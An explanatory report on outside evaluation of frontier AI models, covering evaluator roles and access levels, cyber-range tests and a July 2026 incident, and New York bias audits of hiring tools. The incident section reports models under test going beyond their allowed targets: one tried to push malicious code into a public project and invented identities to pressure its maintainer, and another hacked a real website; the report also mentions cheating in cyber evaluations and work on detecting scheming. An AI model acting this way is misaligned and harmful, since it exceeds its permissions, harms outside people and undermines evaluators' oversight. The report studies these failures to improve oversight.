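| METR | How did a model misbehave during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and what did existing tests and monitors miss? | Versions of the model from that run, transcripts and monitoring records |
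| Transluce | How well do OpenAI's own alignment tests capture deception and similar behaviour? | Selected tests, transcripts, safety documents and a handful of models |

Apollo's job is divided further into four claims: that training did not reward subversion (attempts by a model to undermine the controls on it), that strong tests do not bring subversion out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Writing the scope this way is useful because evidence can disprove one claim without disproving the others. For example, a model might behave well in every test even though its training rewarded subversion.

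METR has a narrower subject, a training run that OpenAI chose, but more freedom, because it sets its own priorities for searching the run. Goodfire's findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve safety. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's arrangement looks much like contract work for OpenAI, and it resembles the supplementary help described earlier more than an independent check.

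Assigning a question to a specialist does little good if the specialist can't get the evidence to answer it. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that, according to Apollo, OpenAI narrowed the pilot. Apollo may therefore be unable to determine whether models can act against users. Transluce can ask for more access during its six weeks, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions, so readers will at least know which parts of the question remain unanswered.

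Anthropic uses both specialists and a generalist. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company names METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and mentions early talks with others, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. A METR team has access similar to an Anthropic employee's.

METR reviewed a single section of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, on the danger that AI will automate AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. The narrow scope allowed METR to disagree with one claim while accepting the overall conclusion, but it also means that the review doesn't cover the risk of a biological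 attack.

### Why each job needs different access

Charnock and colleagues describe access in terms of what an evaluator can do with the model, what it learns about the model, and how long it has. They combine these into three levels, each of which includes everything in the level before it:

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, "black-box" | Questions and answers, including from versions without safety training or filters; raw chain of thought | System prompt, sensitive topics in the training data, statements about internal tests, details of safeguards | At least 20 business days |
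| AL2, "grey-box" | Further training on the evaluator's own data; the probabilities behind the words the model produces | Internal test methods and deployment settings | At least 20 business days |
| AL3, "white-box" | Full view of the model's internal computations; direct tests of its safety filters | Detailed contents of the training data, full internal test reports | More than 20 business days |

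They suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for significant jumps in ability, and AL3 where a release decision depends on the results. They think developers could offer AL2 today.

The access an evaluator needs also depends on the harm. Someone testing hiring software for **bias** mostly needs to send it applications and compare the answers, or to examine records of past decisions. The evaluator should test the version that employers use, with its safeguards on, because that version affects applicants. The records may belong to the employers, in which case the developer cannot supply them. Finding the cause of a bias may require information about how the developer selected its training data, a kind of access that Charnock and colleagues put at AL3.

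**Cyber** evaluators need a model with its safeguards lowered, which is possible at AL1, so that refusals don't hide its abilities. Evaluators who want to know what an attacker could achieve by training the model further need AL2, and those testing the safeguards themselves need to know how those safeguards work. OpenAI and Anthropic have given the British and American government institutes details of their safeguards' design, known weaknesses and the scores their filters assign.

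For **loss of control**, much of the evidence is outside the model. When METR reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report in 2025, it relied partly on internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. Apollo Research cites an incident involving Hugging Face that arose too early in development for tests of the finished model to catch. Charnock and colleagues designed their levels for tests of dangerous capabilities and don't list staff interviews or records of how employees use a model, so an evaluator with full AL3 access could still lack what Apollo needs.

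The labels also aren't fully standard. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, uses the same three levels but puts the raw chain of thought at AL2, not AL1. A contract that promises "AL1 access" therefore may or may not include the raw chain of thought, which matters to an evaluator looking for signs of scheming. It would be safer for the contract to list the specific items the evaluator can access.

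A lack of time can limit an evaluator as much as a lack of access. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo and AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. They think an evaluator with one to three weeks will usually find only obvious weaknesses, because it can't design new tests or repeat failed ones. Extra documents don't help a team that has no time to read them, but deeper access to the model can partly compensate for a short evaluation by giving more precise results from fewer runs.

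### Who tested o3 for what

The Future of Life Institute (2025) asked AI companies which outside organisations had tested their models before release. OpenAI's answer for its o3 model gives enough detail to show which evaluators tested for which harms. The American institute in the table is now called CAISI, and Pattern Labs is a cybersecurity evaluator.

| Harm | US institute | UK institute | METR | Pattern Labs | Apollo |
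|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Yes | Yes | | Yes | |
| Biological weapons | Yes | Yes | | | |
| Chemical weapons | | Yes | | | |
| Acting autonomously | | Yes | Yes | | |
| Scheming and deception | | | | | Yes |
| Manipulating people | | | | | |
| Discrimination | | | | | |

The clearest overlap is in cybersecurity, where Pattern Labs and the two institutes all tested o3. Pattern Labs examined whether the model could evade detection, attack a simulated network and exploit vulnerabilities. OpenAI doesn't say whether or how the two institutes divided cyber testing between them.

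Some of this duplication is useful, because a second team may find an ability that the first failed to bring out. After Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models in 2025, Anthropic said that no single research team could explore all the productive ideas for such tests, according to VentureBeat. But if three teams run the same public benchmark, they learn little more than one would.

Discrimination is the clearest gap. The empty row shows that OpenAI did not list it among the jobs for outsiders. The row could be empty even if someone had tested for discrimination, because OpenAI may have done so internally and the survey covered only the dangers that each company had prioritised. Some auditors specialise in bias, but they usually work for companies that use AI in hiring or lending, and a test of one employer's software reveals little about the same model in another product.

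Apollo was the only evaluator on OpenAI's list that tested for scheming, so none of the others was looking for signs of it that Apollo might have missed. Apollo later widened this work. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists sabotage, deception and scheming among the subjects Apollo assessed for GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026. Apollo also compared the model with versions from before release.

Outsiders can make such a table only if the developer names its evaluators. Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, said in the same survey that it intended to share its model with independent organisations but preferred not to name them.

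### What each extra evaluator costs

Every additional specialist needs a contract, security checks, accounts and company staff to answer questions. For Transluce's six-week pilot, OpenAI reviews and approves each member of the team and provides devices, workspace and computing power. The company has to repeat most of that work for the next assessor. Charnock and colleagues warn that developers may not have enough staff who know how to set up secure access. They suggest using standard terms to avoid a new negotiation for each evaluation, and appointing one person to coordinate the work.

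Adding evaluators also raises the risk of a leak, because more people know the secrets. Suppose each evaluator independently had a 2% chance of a serious leak in a year, a figure invented for illustration. With eight evaluators, the chance of at least one serious leak that year would be about 15%.

The damage from a leak depends on what the evaluator holds. Hurel and colleagues' Access–Risk Matrix rates each type of access against each type of security risk. The rating is high if the access is a main route to the harm, medium if it meaningfully helps, and low if it contributes only indirectly. Permission to change a model's internals is the most dangerous overall, with high ratings for tampering, bypassing safeguards and using the model to cause harm. Permission to read the internals carries a high risk of theft. Asking the model questions is among the safest kinds of access, but it still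 rates high for bypassing safeguards, because someone who can ask enough questions can learn where the refusals fail.

Hurel and colleagues also rate test results high for accidental exposure, so a cyber or biology specialist may hold dangerous material even without access to the model's weights.

The ratings, which Hurel and colleagues describe as indicative, reflect the judgement of experts in workshops and consultations rather than a count of actual leaks. Google supported the project, and developers have an interest in emphasising the risks of outside access. Still, some evidence suggests the risks are real. In 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full model soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. In 2026 METR reported that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes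 they reached nothing sensitive.

Splitting the work can also reduce the damage from any one leak, if each specialist receives only the access its job requires. A bias evaluator with access to a released product has few secrets to leak. Hurel and colleagues recommend limiting access to what the agreed test needs and having that access expire automatically. A developer that gives all eight evaluators the same broad access would face the higher risk of a leak without reducing the damage from one.

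Because specialists are scarce, the same few organisations work for many clients. METR has studied internal models from four leading developers. SecureBio works with Anthropic and has contracts with both the European Commission and CAISI. Charnock and colleagues point out that such evaluators could unintentionally carry know-how from one developer to another. A break-in at one of them could also expose several developers.

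### One generalist or several specialists

A single evaluator with a broad scope would avoid much of the repeated set-up and could follow a problem across different kinds of harm. If a model hid its intentions while breaking into a network, the same team would see both the deception and the hacking, and no one could assume that another contractor was responsible for the case.

Accenture's work for Anthropic comes closest to this. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will try to make models misbehave, assess their alignment and test their safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic values Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI, which a research nonprofit may lack. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years, roughly a hundred times the value of the EU tender.

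Money can buy breadth more easily than rare expertise. A generalist still has to recruit virologists and people who understand scheming from the same small group as everyone else. A flaw in its methods may affect its findings on every harm, and the developer will have no second evaluator to compare it with. METR's review of Anthropic's risk report is a good argument for specialists. METR had extensive private data and years of experience in measuring what AI can do on its own, and it found a possible threshold crossing that Anthropic had judged differently. Even then, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), both METR's and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to interpret much of the evidence.

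The British institute's work on o3 covered cyber, chemical and biological abilities, autonomy and safeguards within one organisation. This suggests that the choice is partly about whether the specialists work for one organisation or several. Governments can bring them together because they can pay for several expert teams and already have secure systems. The FAR.AI consortium is a compromise, since the Commission deals with one lead contractor while the specialists stay in separate organisations.

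A specialist is worth the cost when a harm is severe and testing for it takes rare knowledge. Cybersecurity and biology probably justify two specialists each, because missing a dangerous ability in either field could lead to so much damage. A generalist is more useful for testing risks that span several fields and for testing ordinary business use. A generalist could also test for harms not assigned to any specialist, but only if the commissioning body lists them in the contract.

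## Cybersecurity tests

Three outside evaluators tested OpenAI's o3 for hacking, more than tested it for any other harm. Cyber evaluators design their own tasks but follow much the same steps, starting with a question someone needs answered.

OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity supplies one such question. It concerns "hardened" systems, which their owners have set up to resist attack. According to OpenAI, a model reaches the threshold if it can do either of two things:

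- find unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems and build working attacks on them, without human help
- devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a broad goal

A regulator worried about amateur criminals would ask how much a model helps a beginner. Measuring this requires a different test, in which volunteers attempt the same tasks with and without the model.

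### From the question to the report

To test what a model can do alone, the evaluator builds a target for it to attack. The simplest version is a capture-the-flag task, in which the model has to find a piece of text, the flag, hidden in a computer system. The British institute AISI began by adapting public tasks of this kind. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) explains that AISI moved beyond them because they were unrealistic and too simple, and rarely included the monitoring that a real intruder would have to avoid. AISI now also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an attacker must complete a long chain of steps. AISI says that experts planted the weaknesses in sequence in its earlier ranges.

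Evaluators also give the model software that lets it run commands, read the results and try again, and they limit how many tokens (short pieces of text) it can process. In April 2026 AISI allowed 100 million tokens for each attempt on a range, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached that limit. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that an attempt of this size cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6 but $1.19 with the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro. A low limit can make a model look safer than it is. AISI found that raising the limit changed both the measured ability of models and how fast the field appeared to advance.

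For these tests, the developer usually switches off the filters that block hacking requests, and the evaluator repeats each attempt because the same model can do well on one and badly on another. *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?* (Bowley, 2026) cites AISI's data on a 32-step range, where Opus 4.6 completed 22 steps in its best run and 11 in its worst.

A program scores the test by comparing the text the model submits with the flag, so no expert has to judge the answer. This makes a hacking test much simpler to score than a test of whether a model gives useful advice on growing a virus. But a matching flag doesn't prove that the model got it by hacking, and in July 2026 AISI reported finding cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. Somebody still has to read the records of what the model did, or at least the suspicious ones, before the score goes into a report.

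An evaluator's report should give the budget, the number of runs, the state of the safeguards and any defences the simulated network lacked. Without these details, readers can't compare two evaluators' scores.

### Why a failure to break in proves less

A model that breaks into a network has shown it has the skill to do so, but a failure may be due to too few tokens, poor tools or bad luck rather than a lack of skill.

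A model that fails a test may never have reached the part that measures the relevant skill. AISI built a range called Cooling Tower to test attacks on operational technology, the computers that control industrial equipment. Mythos Preview failed it in April, but AISI warned against concluding that the model was bad at such attacks, because it had got stuck in the ordinary office systems that came first. AISI reported that by May a newer version of the same model had completed both of the institute's ranges.

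Luck can change the result of a cybersecurity test. A model that succeeds in a quarter of its attempts at a task will fail every time in about one in 18 sets of ten attempts. An evaluator who saw those ten failures might well report that the model couldn't do the task. An attacker who can afford ten attempts with the same model would have a 94% chance of getting in at least once.

A model that is weak in one skill may also still be strong in others. Irregular, a security company that tests models for developers, found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded every time in individual challenges on attacking networks and on finding and exploiting flaws. Its success rate on evading detection was 52%, almost the same as that of the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* concludes that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that the abilities Irregular observed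 did not extend to successful attacks on "fully hardened targets".

In AISI's tests, the same model broke into a hardened network 11 times. AISI's and Irregular's findings may both be correct, since the two evaluators used different targets and have no shared definition of "hardened". But OpenAI's threshold depends on that word, and a regulator who had read only Irregular's report could reasonably have thought the model was further from the threshold than AISI's results suggest.

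### AISI's hardest network, December 2026

AISI published those results on December 1. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that it had tested whether models could find a way into a well-designed company network where nobody had deliberately left one. The network, which AISI called Zero Energy, imitates that of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research.

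*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a test network that the American security company SpecterOps helped build. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security architecture. The network had separate corporate, management and research sections, with protections that included a dedicated machine for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and software that looks for attacks on individual computers. Each model started on an attacker's machine, connected to the network but without a login to its systems. AISI told the model to gain administrative control of the research section and gave it no hints.

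| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |

An infrastructure fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). Some headlines, such as Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), gave a time only about a third of GPT-6.2 Astra's median.

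The models formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on any earlier range. It comes close to the second half of OpenAI's threshold for the Critical level, which is devising a new attack on a hardened target when given a broad goal. OpenAI had said before releasing Astra that it couldn't rule out the Critical level.

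AISI also found a misconfigured router in its own set-up, which allowed the models to reach protected internal services without first breaking into the company's outward-facing machines. The results therefore don't show that the models could have got through the network as AISI designed it. The comparison between models is more reliable, because GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same advantage and still failed every time.

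Other conditions also favoured the attacker. Zorz lists several:

- No human or AI defenders responded to the intrusion.
- AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, because it worked badly with the simulation.
- The systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.

The network was also small and ran entirely on the company's own machines, while most organisations now rely on cloud services. It is hard to know whether real networks would be easier or harder to attack, because they have extra defences but also forgotten computers and careless users. AISI thinks that better software around the models, larger budgets or a human guide could all have improved the models' results. It did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

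Even with these reservations, the change since April is large. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) compares the new range with The Last Ones, an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps of that attack, but it succeeded in only three of ten attempts. According to The Decoder, the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. Bowley, an outsider, roughly estimated at the time that each success cost $2,900 to $3,500, more than hiring a human for the same job. By December, a different model's success on a much harder network cost $168.

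AISI had expected its test to last "for a lot longer", according to *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026). Now that a model has passed in every run, the cyber range can't show whether the next model is better, but it can still show whether a cheaper one has caught up. Anyone who commissions cyber tests for several years therefore needs to pay for new ranges as well as more runs on the old ones.

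### When the tests reached real systems

Four months earlier, AISI and Irregular had each disclosed that models under test had acted against real people or organisations.

AISI was comparing an old range with a new one, using seven models in 122 runs. It gave the models internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. The instructions named the simulated networks that the models could attack and several systems that were off limits. But OpenAI (2026) explains that AISI had not told the models how they were allowed to use the internet.

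Models took 19 actions against outside targets across 10 of the runs. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) attributes 17 of them to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, in 9 of its 43 runs, and two to GPT-5.6 Sol, in 1 of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

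Other mistakes by AISI contributed. In some runs, faulty instructions made the task appear impossible to solve without going out of bounds. Models also misbehaved in runs where the instructions were correct, so the faulty instructions can't be the whole explanation. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

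On July 28, after the models had been active for three days, AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving its systems. Staff stopped the tests within about an hour. AISI had no dedicated real-time monitoring for the evaluation. OpenAI learned of the incident on August 3, six days after AISI found it. A contract between developer and evaluator could have required earlier notice.

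The incident also made some of the runs dependent on earlier ones, because one model left public messages and accounts that later models found and used. An evaluator who counts such runs as separate attempts may overestimate what a model can do alone.

Irregular made a simpler mistake. It meant to isolate its capture-the-flag tasks from the internet and told the models that they had no access, but a configuration error gave them access. In one task, the name of a fictional target matched a real web address, and a model broke into the real site, apparently taking it for part of the exercise. Irregular notified OpenAI on July 29, paused the tests, informed those affected and added safeguards. It also reported related incidents with other developers' models in the same environment, so one evaluator's error affected several clients.

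According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, some commentators wondered whether the incidents were a stunt to advertise the new models' power. However, AISI has no model to sell, and GitHub, which hosted the software project, confirmed that some of the activity had broken its rules. The disclosures also embarrassed the evaluators at least as much as they flattered the developers.

Both evaluators knew a great deal about hacking but lacked a safe procedure for testing a capable attacker. Running such tests safely is a separate skill, and clients should check for it separately. Having developers run the tests themselves would not solve the problem, because an evaluation run by OpenAI had led to the break-in at Hugging Face.

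AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations and resumed most of its testing around October 1. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports three changes: tighter control of internet access, monitoring of evaluations as they run, and a review of how AISI designs tests and their environments. AISI had also promised to check that models can solve each task by the intended route, and to have METR review the incident. OpenAI said it would review how it agrees on scope with outside testers, when it allows internet access or lowered safeguards, and how quickly testers must report an incident.

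The new controls may lead evaluators to underestimate the danger, because a model without free internet access has fewer tools than a real attacker. Loosening the controls again would still be hard to justify, because in simulations reported in September, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra attempted unauthorised attacks through software projects more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

### What CREST and Common Criteria can certify

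The security industry has ways to approve testers and laboratories. A regulator could borrow from them, although none was designed for testing AI models.

CREST, a non-profit body that began in Britain, accredits companies that sell penetration tests, in which testers try to break into a client's systems with the client's permission. It assesses a company's procedures, testing methods and handling of data, and runs exams for individual testers. Member companies sign a code of conduct, and clients can complain to CREST if a member breaks it.

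Some penetration-testing standards would help directly with AI evaluations. People who can pass a demanding exam in network attacks have the skills to build a realistic test network and recognise when a model has done something new. Penetration testers also work under written rules that specify which systems they may touch, when they must stop and whom they must call if something goes wrong. AISI and Irregular needed the same rules for the models they tested, and most of the points that OpenAI promised to review would be normal in a penetration-testing contract.

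But a penetration test examines the client's network, and the client trusts the tester to respect the limits. An AI evaluation uses a network to measure the attacker, which is the AI model, and nobody can assume that the model will stay within bounds. A CREST exam doesn't test whether someone can contain such a model, bring out its full ability, choose a fair token budget or notice that two runs have influenced each other.

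Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as smart cards, firewalls and operating systems. The maker sets out what its product should protect against. An approved laboratory examines the evidence and tries to defeat the protections. A national body then issues a certificate, which other participating countries may recognise.

Such a certificate could give a client some confidence in the parts of a test environment that keep a model contained, such as the software that separates one virtual machine from another. It would not have prevented the known failures, because Irregular's internet connection and AISI's router were both configuration errors. A certificate covers a particular version of a product in a particular configuration, and a certified firewall with the wrong settings will still let traffic through. Clients would do better to require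 that, before each evaluation starts, someone who did not build the environment tries to connect to the outside world from inside it.

Common Criteria is even less suited to the model itself. The laboratory checks whether a product provides the protection its maker claims, whereas "this model cannot hack a hardened network" is a claim about the limits of an ability. Failed attacks can support that claim but never prove it. A developer could describe its filters against hacking requests as a security feature and have a laboratory attack them. However, these evaluations commonly take months, and the developer may have changed the filters or replaced the model before it receives the certificate.

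An accreditation body that wanted to cover AI cyber evaluators would therefore have to add containment, elicitation and the analysis of repeated runs to its scope. Governments have started to publish good practice that it could use. Australia has issued guidance called *Securing AI testing environments*. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) sets out practices for developers that could later inform formal standards, though AISI does not intend to make them compulsory.

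## Bias tests

Bias evaluators mostly do arithmetic on records of past decisions, and they seldom need a simulated network or a way to contain the model. The hard part is choosing which records to count and whom to compare. In July 2023, New York City became the first place in the world to require outside bias audits of commercial hiring software, so it has the longest experience with them.

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* forbids employers to screen candidates with an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has reviewed the tool within the past year and the employer has posted a summary of the audit online. Such a tool might sort CVs or score applicants for "culture fit". The law calls the review a bias audit, but it requires only an evaluation of the tool's results.

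### From hiring records to an impact ratio

The auditor starts with records of how many people in each group applied and how many the tool moved forward. The groups are based on sex, the racial and ethnic categories on a federal employment form, and combinations of the two, such as Asian women. The records can come from one employer or several that use the same tool. If there are too few records, the auditor may use "test data" from elsewhere, and the summary must explain where the data came from.

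The auditor then works out an impact ratio for each group:

impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the highest group's selection rate

Suppose a tool selects 60 of 200 women (30%) and 100 of 250 men (40%). The women's impact ratio is 30 ÷ 40, or 0.75. Under the four-fifths rule, American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign that a hiring method may be discriminating. A ratio this low is a reason to investigate but does not prove that anyone broke the law. Selecting four more women would have raised the ratio to 0.8.

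When a tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median of the whole sample. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues argue in *Local Law 144* (2023) that this can miss bias because it ignores the rest of the distribution. For example, women and men could be equally likely to score above the median, but if an employer interviews only the top tenth, nearly everyone interviewed could be a man.

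The employer must publish the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants, and the rates and ratios for each group. It must also publish how many people the auditor left out because their sex or race was unknown. The law sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply.

### How pooling hides bias

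An auditor who combines records from different jobs can make bias disappear. Sarah Bana, an assistant professor at Chapman University, gave an example to Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*: a tool favours one group for warehouse jobs and disfavours it for finance jobs. With invented numbers, it looks like this:

| Job | Black applicants selected | White applicants selected | Lower group's impact ratio |
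|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.67 |
| Finance | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.67 |
| Both together | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 1.00 |

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) found roughly this pattern in the records of 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. A single company, pymetrics, had screened all the applicants using online games. Across all jobs, its software recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a comfortable ratio of 0.90. But when each job was examined separately, 10.6% of the positions with enough data showed adverse impact on Black applicants, and those positions received about a quarter of all applications from Black candidates.

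American discrimination guidelines call for comparing applicants for the same job. But in the example in New York's rule, a vendor provides data from several employers, and the auditor appears to combine it all. An auditor who followed that example could therefore have reported only the 0.90 figure for pymetrics. The records date from before the city began enforcing its law, so they are evidence about the test, not about how employers responded to the law.

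### Small groups and missing records

Looking at each job separately leaves fewer people in each comparison. If a tool selects 6 of 20 women and 10 of 25 men, the ratio is still 0.75, but chance could easily explain the gap. Bommasani and colleagues used a standard test for the difference between two rates, which counts a gap as significant when z reaches 1.96. The gap is significant for the original 450 applicants, where z is about 2.2, but not for these 45, where it is 0.7. New York's rule does not require auditors to run this test.

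The rule lets an auditor leave out the ratio for any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. In one of the city's own examples, the tool selected 7 of 17 Native American women, which gives a ratio of 0.79, the only one in the example below 0.8. That ratio is unstable, since one more selection would have raised it to 0.90. The auditor could lawfully omit it, though the summary would still have to give the number of applicants, their selection rate and the reason for the omission. Omitting such a ratio is reasonable in any single audit, but if every auditor does it every year, nobody finds out how these tools treat Native American applicants.

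Missing records can matter even more, since many applicants don't state their race or sex. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación et al., 2025) calculates how far a ratio could move if all the unknown applicants belonged to one group. If the earlier example had 50 more applicants of unknown sex, and all were women whom the tool rejected, the women's selection rate would be 60 of 250, or 24%, and the ratio would be 0.60. If the tool had selected all 50 women, the rate would be 110 of 250, or 44%, and the ratio would be 1.10. The auditor would publish 0.75 in both cases.

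Of the audits Gerchick and colleagues collected, 83% lacked race or sex data for some applicants. In the audits that reported how many applicants lacked this data, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 under the extreme assumption. The researchers accept that this assumption is unlikely to hold. When they assumed instead that those applicants resembled the others, the figure fell to 28%.

Test data can make the result of a bias test meaningless. Some auditors used a random number generator to score invented applicants, so the ratios they calculated contained no information about the tool.

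### When two kinds of fairness conflict

Suppose the job in the first example requires a licence, which 60 of the 200 women and 100 of the 250 men hold. A tool that selects exactly the licence holders makes no mistakes and treats every qualified applicant alike, but its impact ratio is still 0.75. To reach 1.00, it would have to select 20 women without a licence or turn away 25 men who have one. Better software can't satisfy both kinds of fairness as long as the groups differ in the share of people who hold the licence.

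Under American law, resolving the conflict depends on whether the requirement is really necessary for the job and whether a less discriminatory method would work as well. The selection records don't contain either answer. The answers would be especially hard to find for pymetrics, because the company trained each model on the game results of at least 50 people already in the role. If the employer had hired those people unfairly, a model could be good at finding similar people and still repeat the unfairness.

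An impact ratio also doesn't measure how a tool treats individuals. Among people who applied for ten jobs through pymetrics, the software turned down 4% for all ten, more than chance would predict. A tool could repeatedly reject equal shares of every group in this way and still have perfect ratios.

### What employers published

The first large check on the New York law came within months. For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 Cornell students act as job seekers in October and November 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer's web pages. The students covered 391 employers. After follow-up emails, the researchers had found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling applicants about the tool. Only 11 employers had posted both.

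The other employers may not have broken the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Each employer makes this judgement for itself, and two employers using identical software can have different duties. An outsider who finds no audit therefore cannot tell whether the employer has ignored the law, has decided that it doesn't apply, or has no such tool. The study's title refers to this problem. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

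In the reports the researchers found, only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. Interviews suggest that these reports make the tools look less biased than they are. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* and concluded that the law had not established an effective auditing regime. According to Wright and colleagues, auditors in these interviews said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, have ratios below 0.8, and several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Auditors have a commercial reason to say that bias is common, but no obvious reason to invent clients who hide results. At least one employer had also taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 before the study began.

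Gerchick and colleagues later gathered every audit they could find up to November 2024, 116 in all, from 31 organisations. In 53% of them, at least one ratio was below 0.8. This is consistent with the earlier figure, because one audit can contain dozens of ratios and a single low one puts it in the 53%. The finding makes the published audits look less selective than the 2024 numbers suggested. But the researchers found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, and only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023 were followed by another in 2024.

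### Enforcing the duty to be tested

New York would still learn little if it corrected every flaw in the calculation, because an employer can usually avoid the test. Employers have an incentive not to publish an audit, since the penalty is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, while publishing a low ratio gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue them.

The city has also done little to find violators. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's consumer and worker protection department relied on complaints, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. The department found one problem when it examined the postings of 32 companies, while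 the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies. The department lacked expertise but had not consulted the city's technology office, which had it.

The department agreed to most of the recommendations, including better handling of complaints and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate. Its new commissioner, Sam Levine, has more money and staff. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) tells companies to expect more aggressive enforcement from the department in general. Gerchick and colleagues would go further and require employers to register an audit with the city before they use a tool. That would make missing audits much easier to spot, provided the city also stopped letting employers decide whether they are covered.

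Private lawsuits may put more pressure on employers than the fines. Dunham reports that, in a case against Workday, a large supplier of hiring software, a judge has ruled that the supplier can count as an employer under federal discrimination law. Bana thinks most of the legal risk still lies with the company doing the hiring.

Federal policy is moving the other way. In July 2026 the EEOC (2026), the federal agency for employment discrimination, proposed to end the reports from which New York takes its race and sex categories. According to the law firm Ogletree, the agency also planned to rescind at least part of the guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule, with final action projected for November 2026. The Justice Department has concluded that the guidelines on this kind of liability are unconstitutional, though DLA Piper's *US federal* bulletin advises employers to keep monitoring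 their results. New York wrote the impact ratio into its own rule, so auditors can still calculate it. But employers may collect less of the data required, and they will worry less about a ratio of 0.75 if no federal agency is likely to act on it.

### Testing a general-purpose chatbot

To test a general-purpose chatbot for bias, an evaluator has to invent the cases. A hiring tool has a list of applicants and decisions to examine, but a chatbot may screen CVs for one customer and plan holidays for the next, and its developer may have no record of who was affected. A common method is to write a request, change only a detail that suggests race, sex or disability, such as a name, and compare the answers. As in cyber tests, each version needs several runs.

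Name-swap tests also need a different measure, because the impact ratio can hide changes in individual outcomes. If an evaluator submits 1,000 CVs to a chatbot under two names each, the chatbot might recommend 360 of them under both names, 40 only under the first name and 20 only under the second. The totals would be 400 and 380, giving an impact ratio of 0.95, even though the name alone changed the outcome for 60 CVs. Swapping names can also miss bias against a group. The pymetrics games contained no names, so this method would have found nothing there, although the software did disadvantage Black applicants for some jobs.

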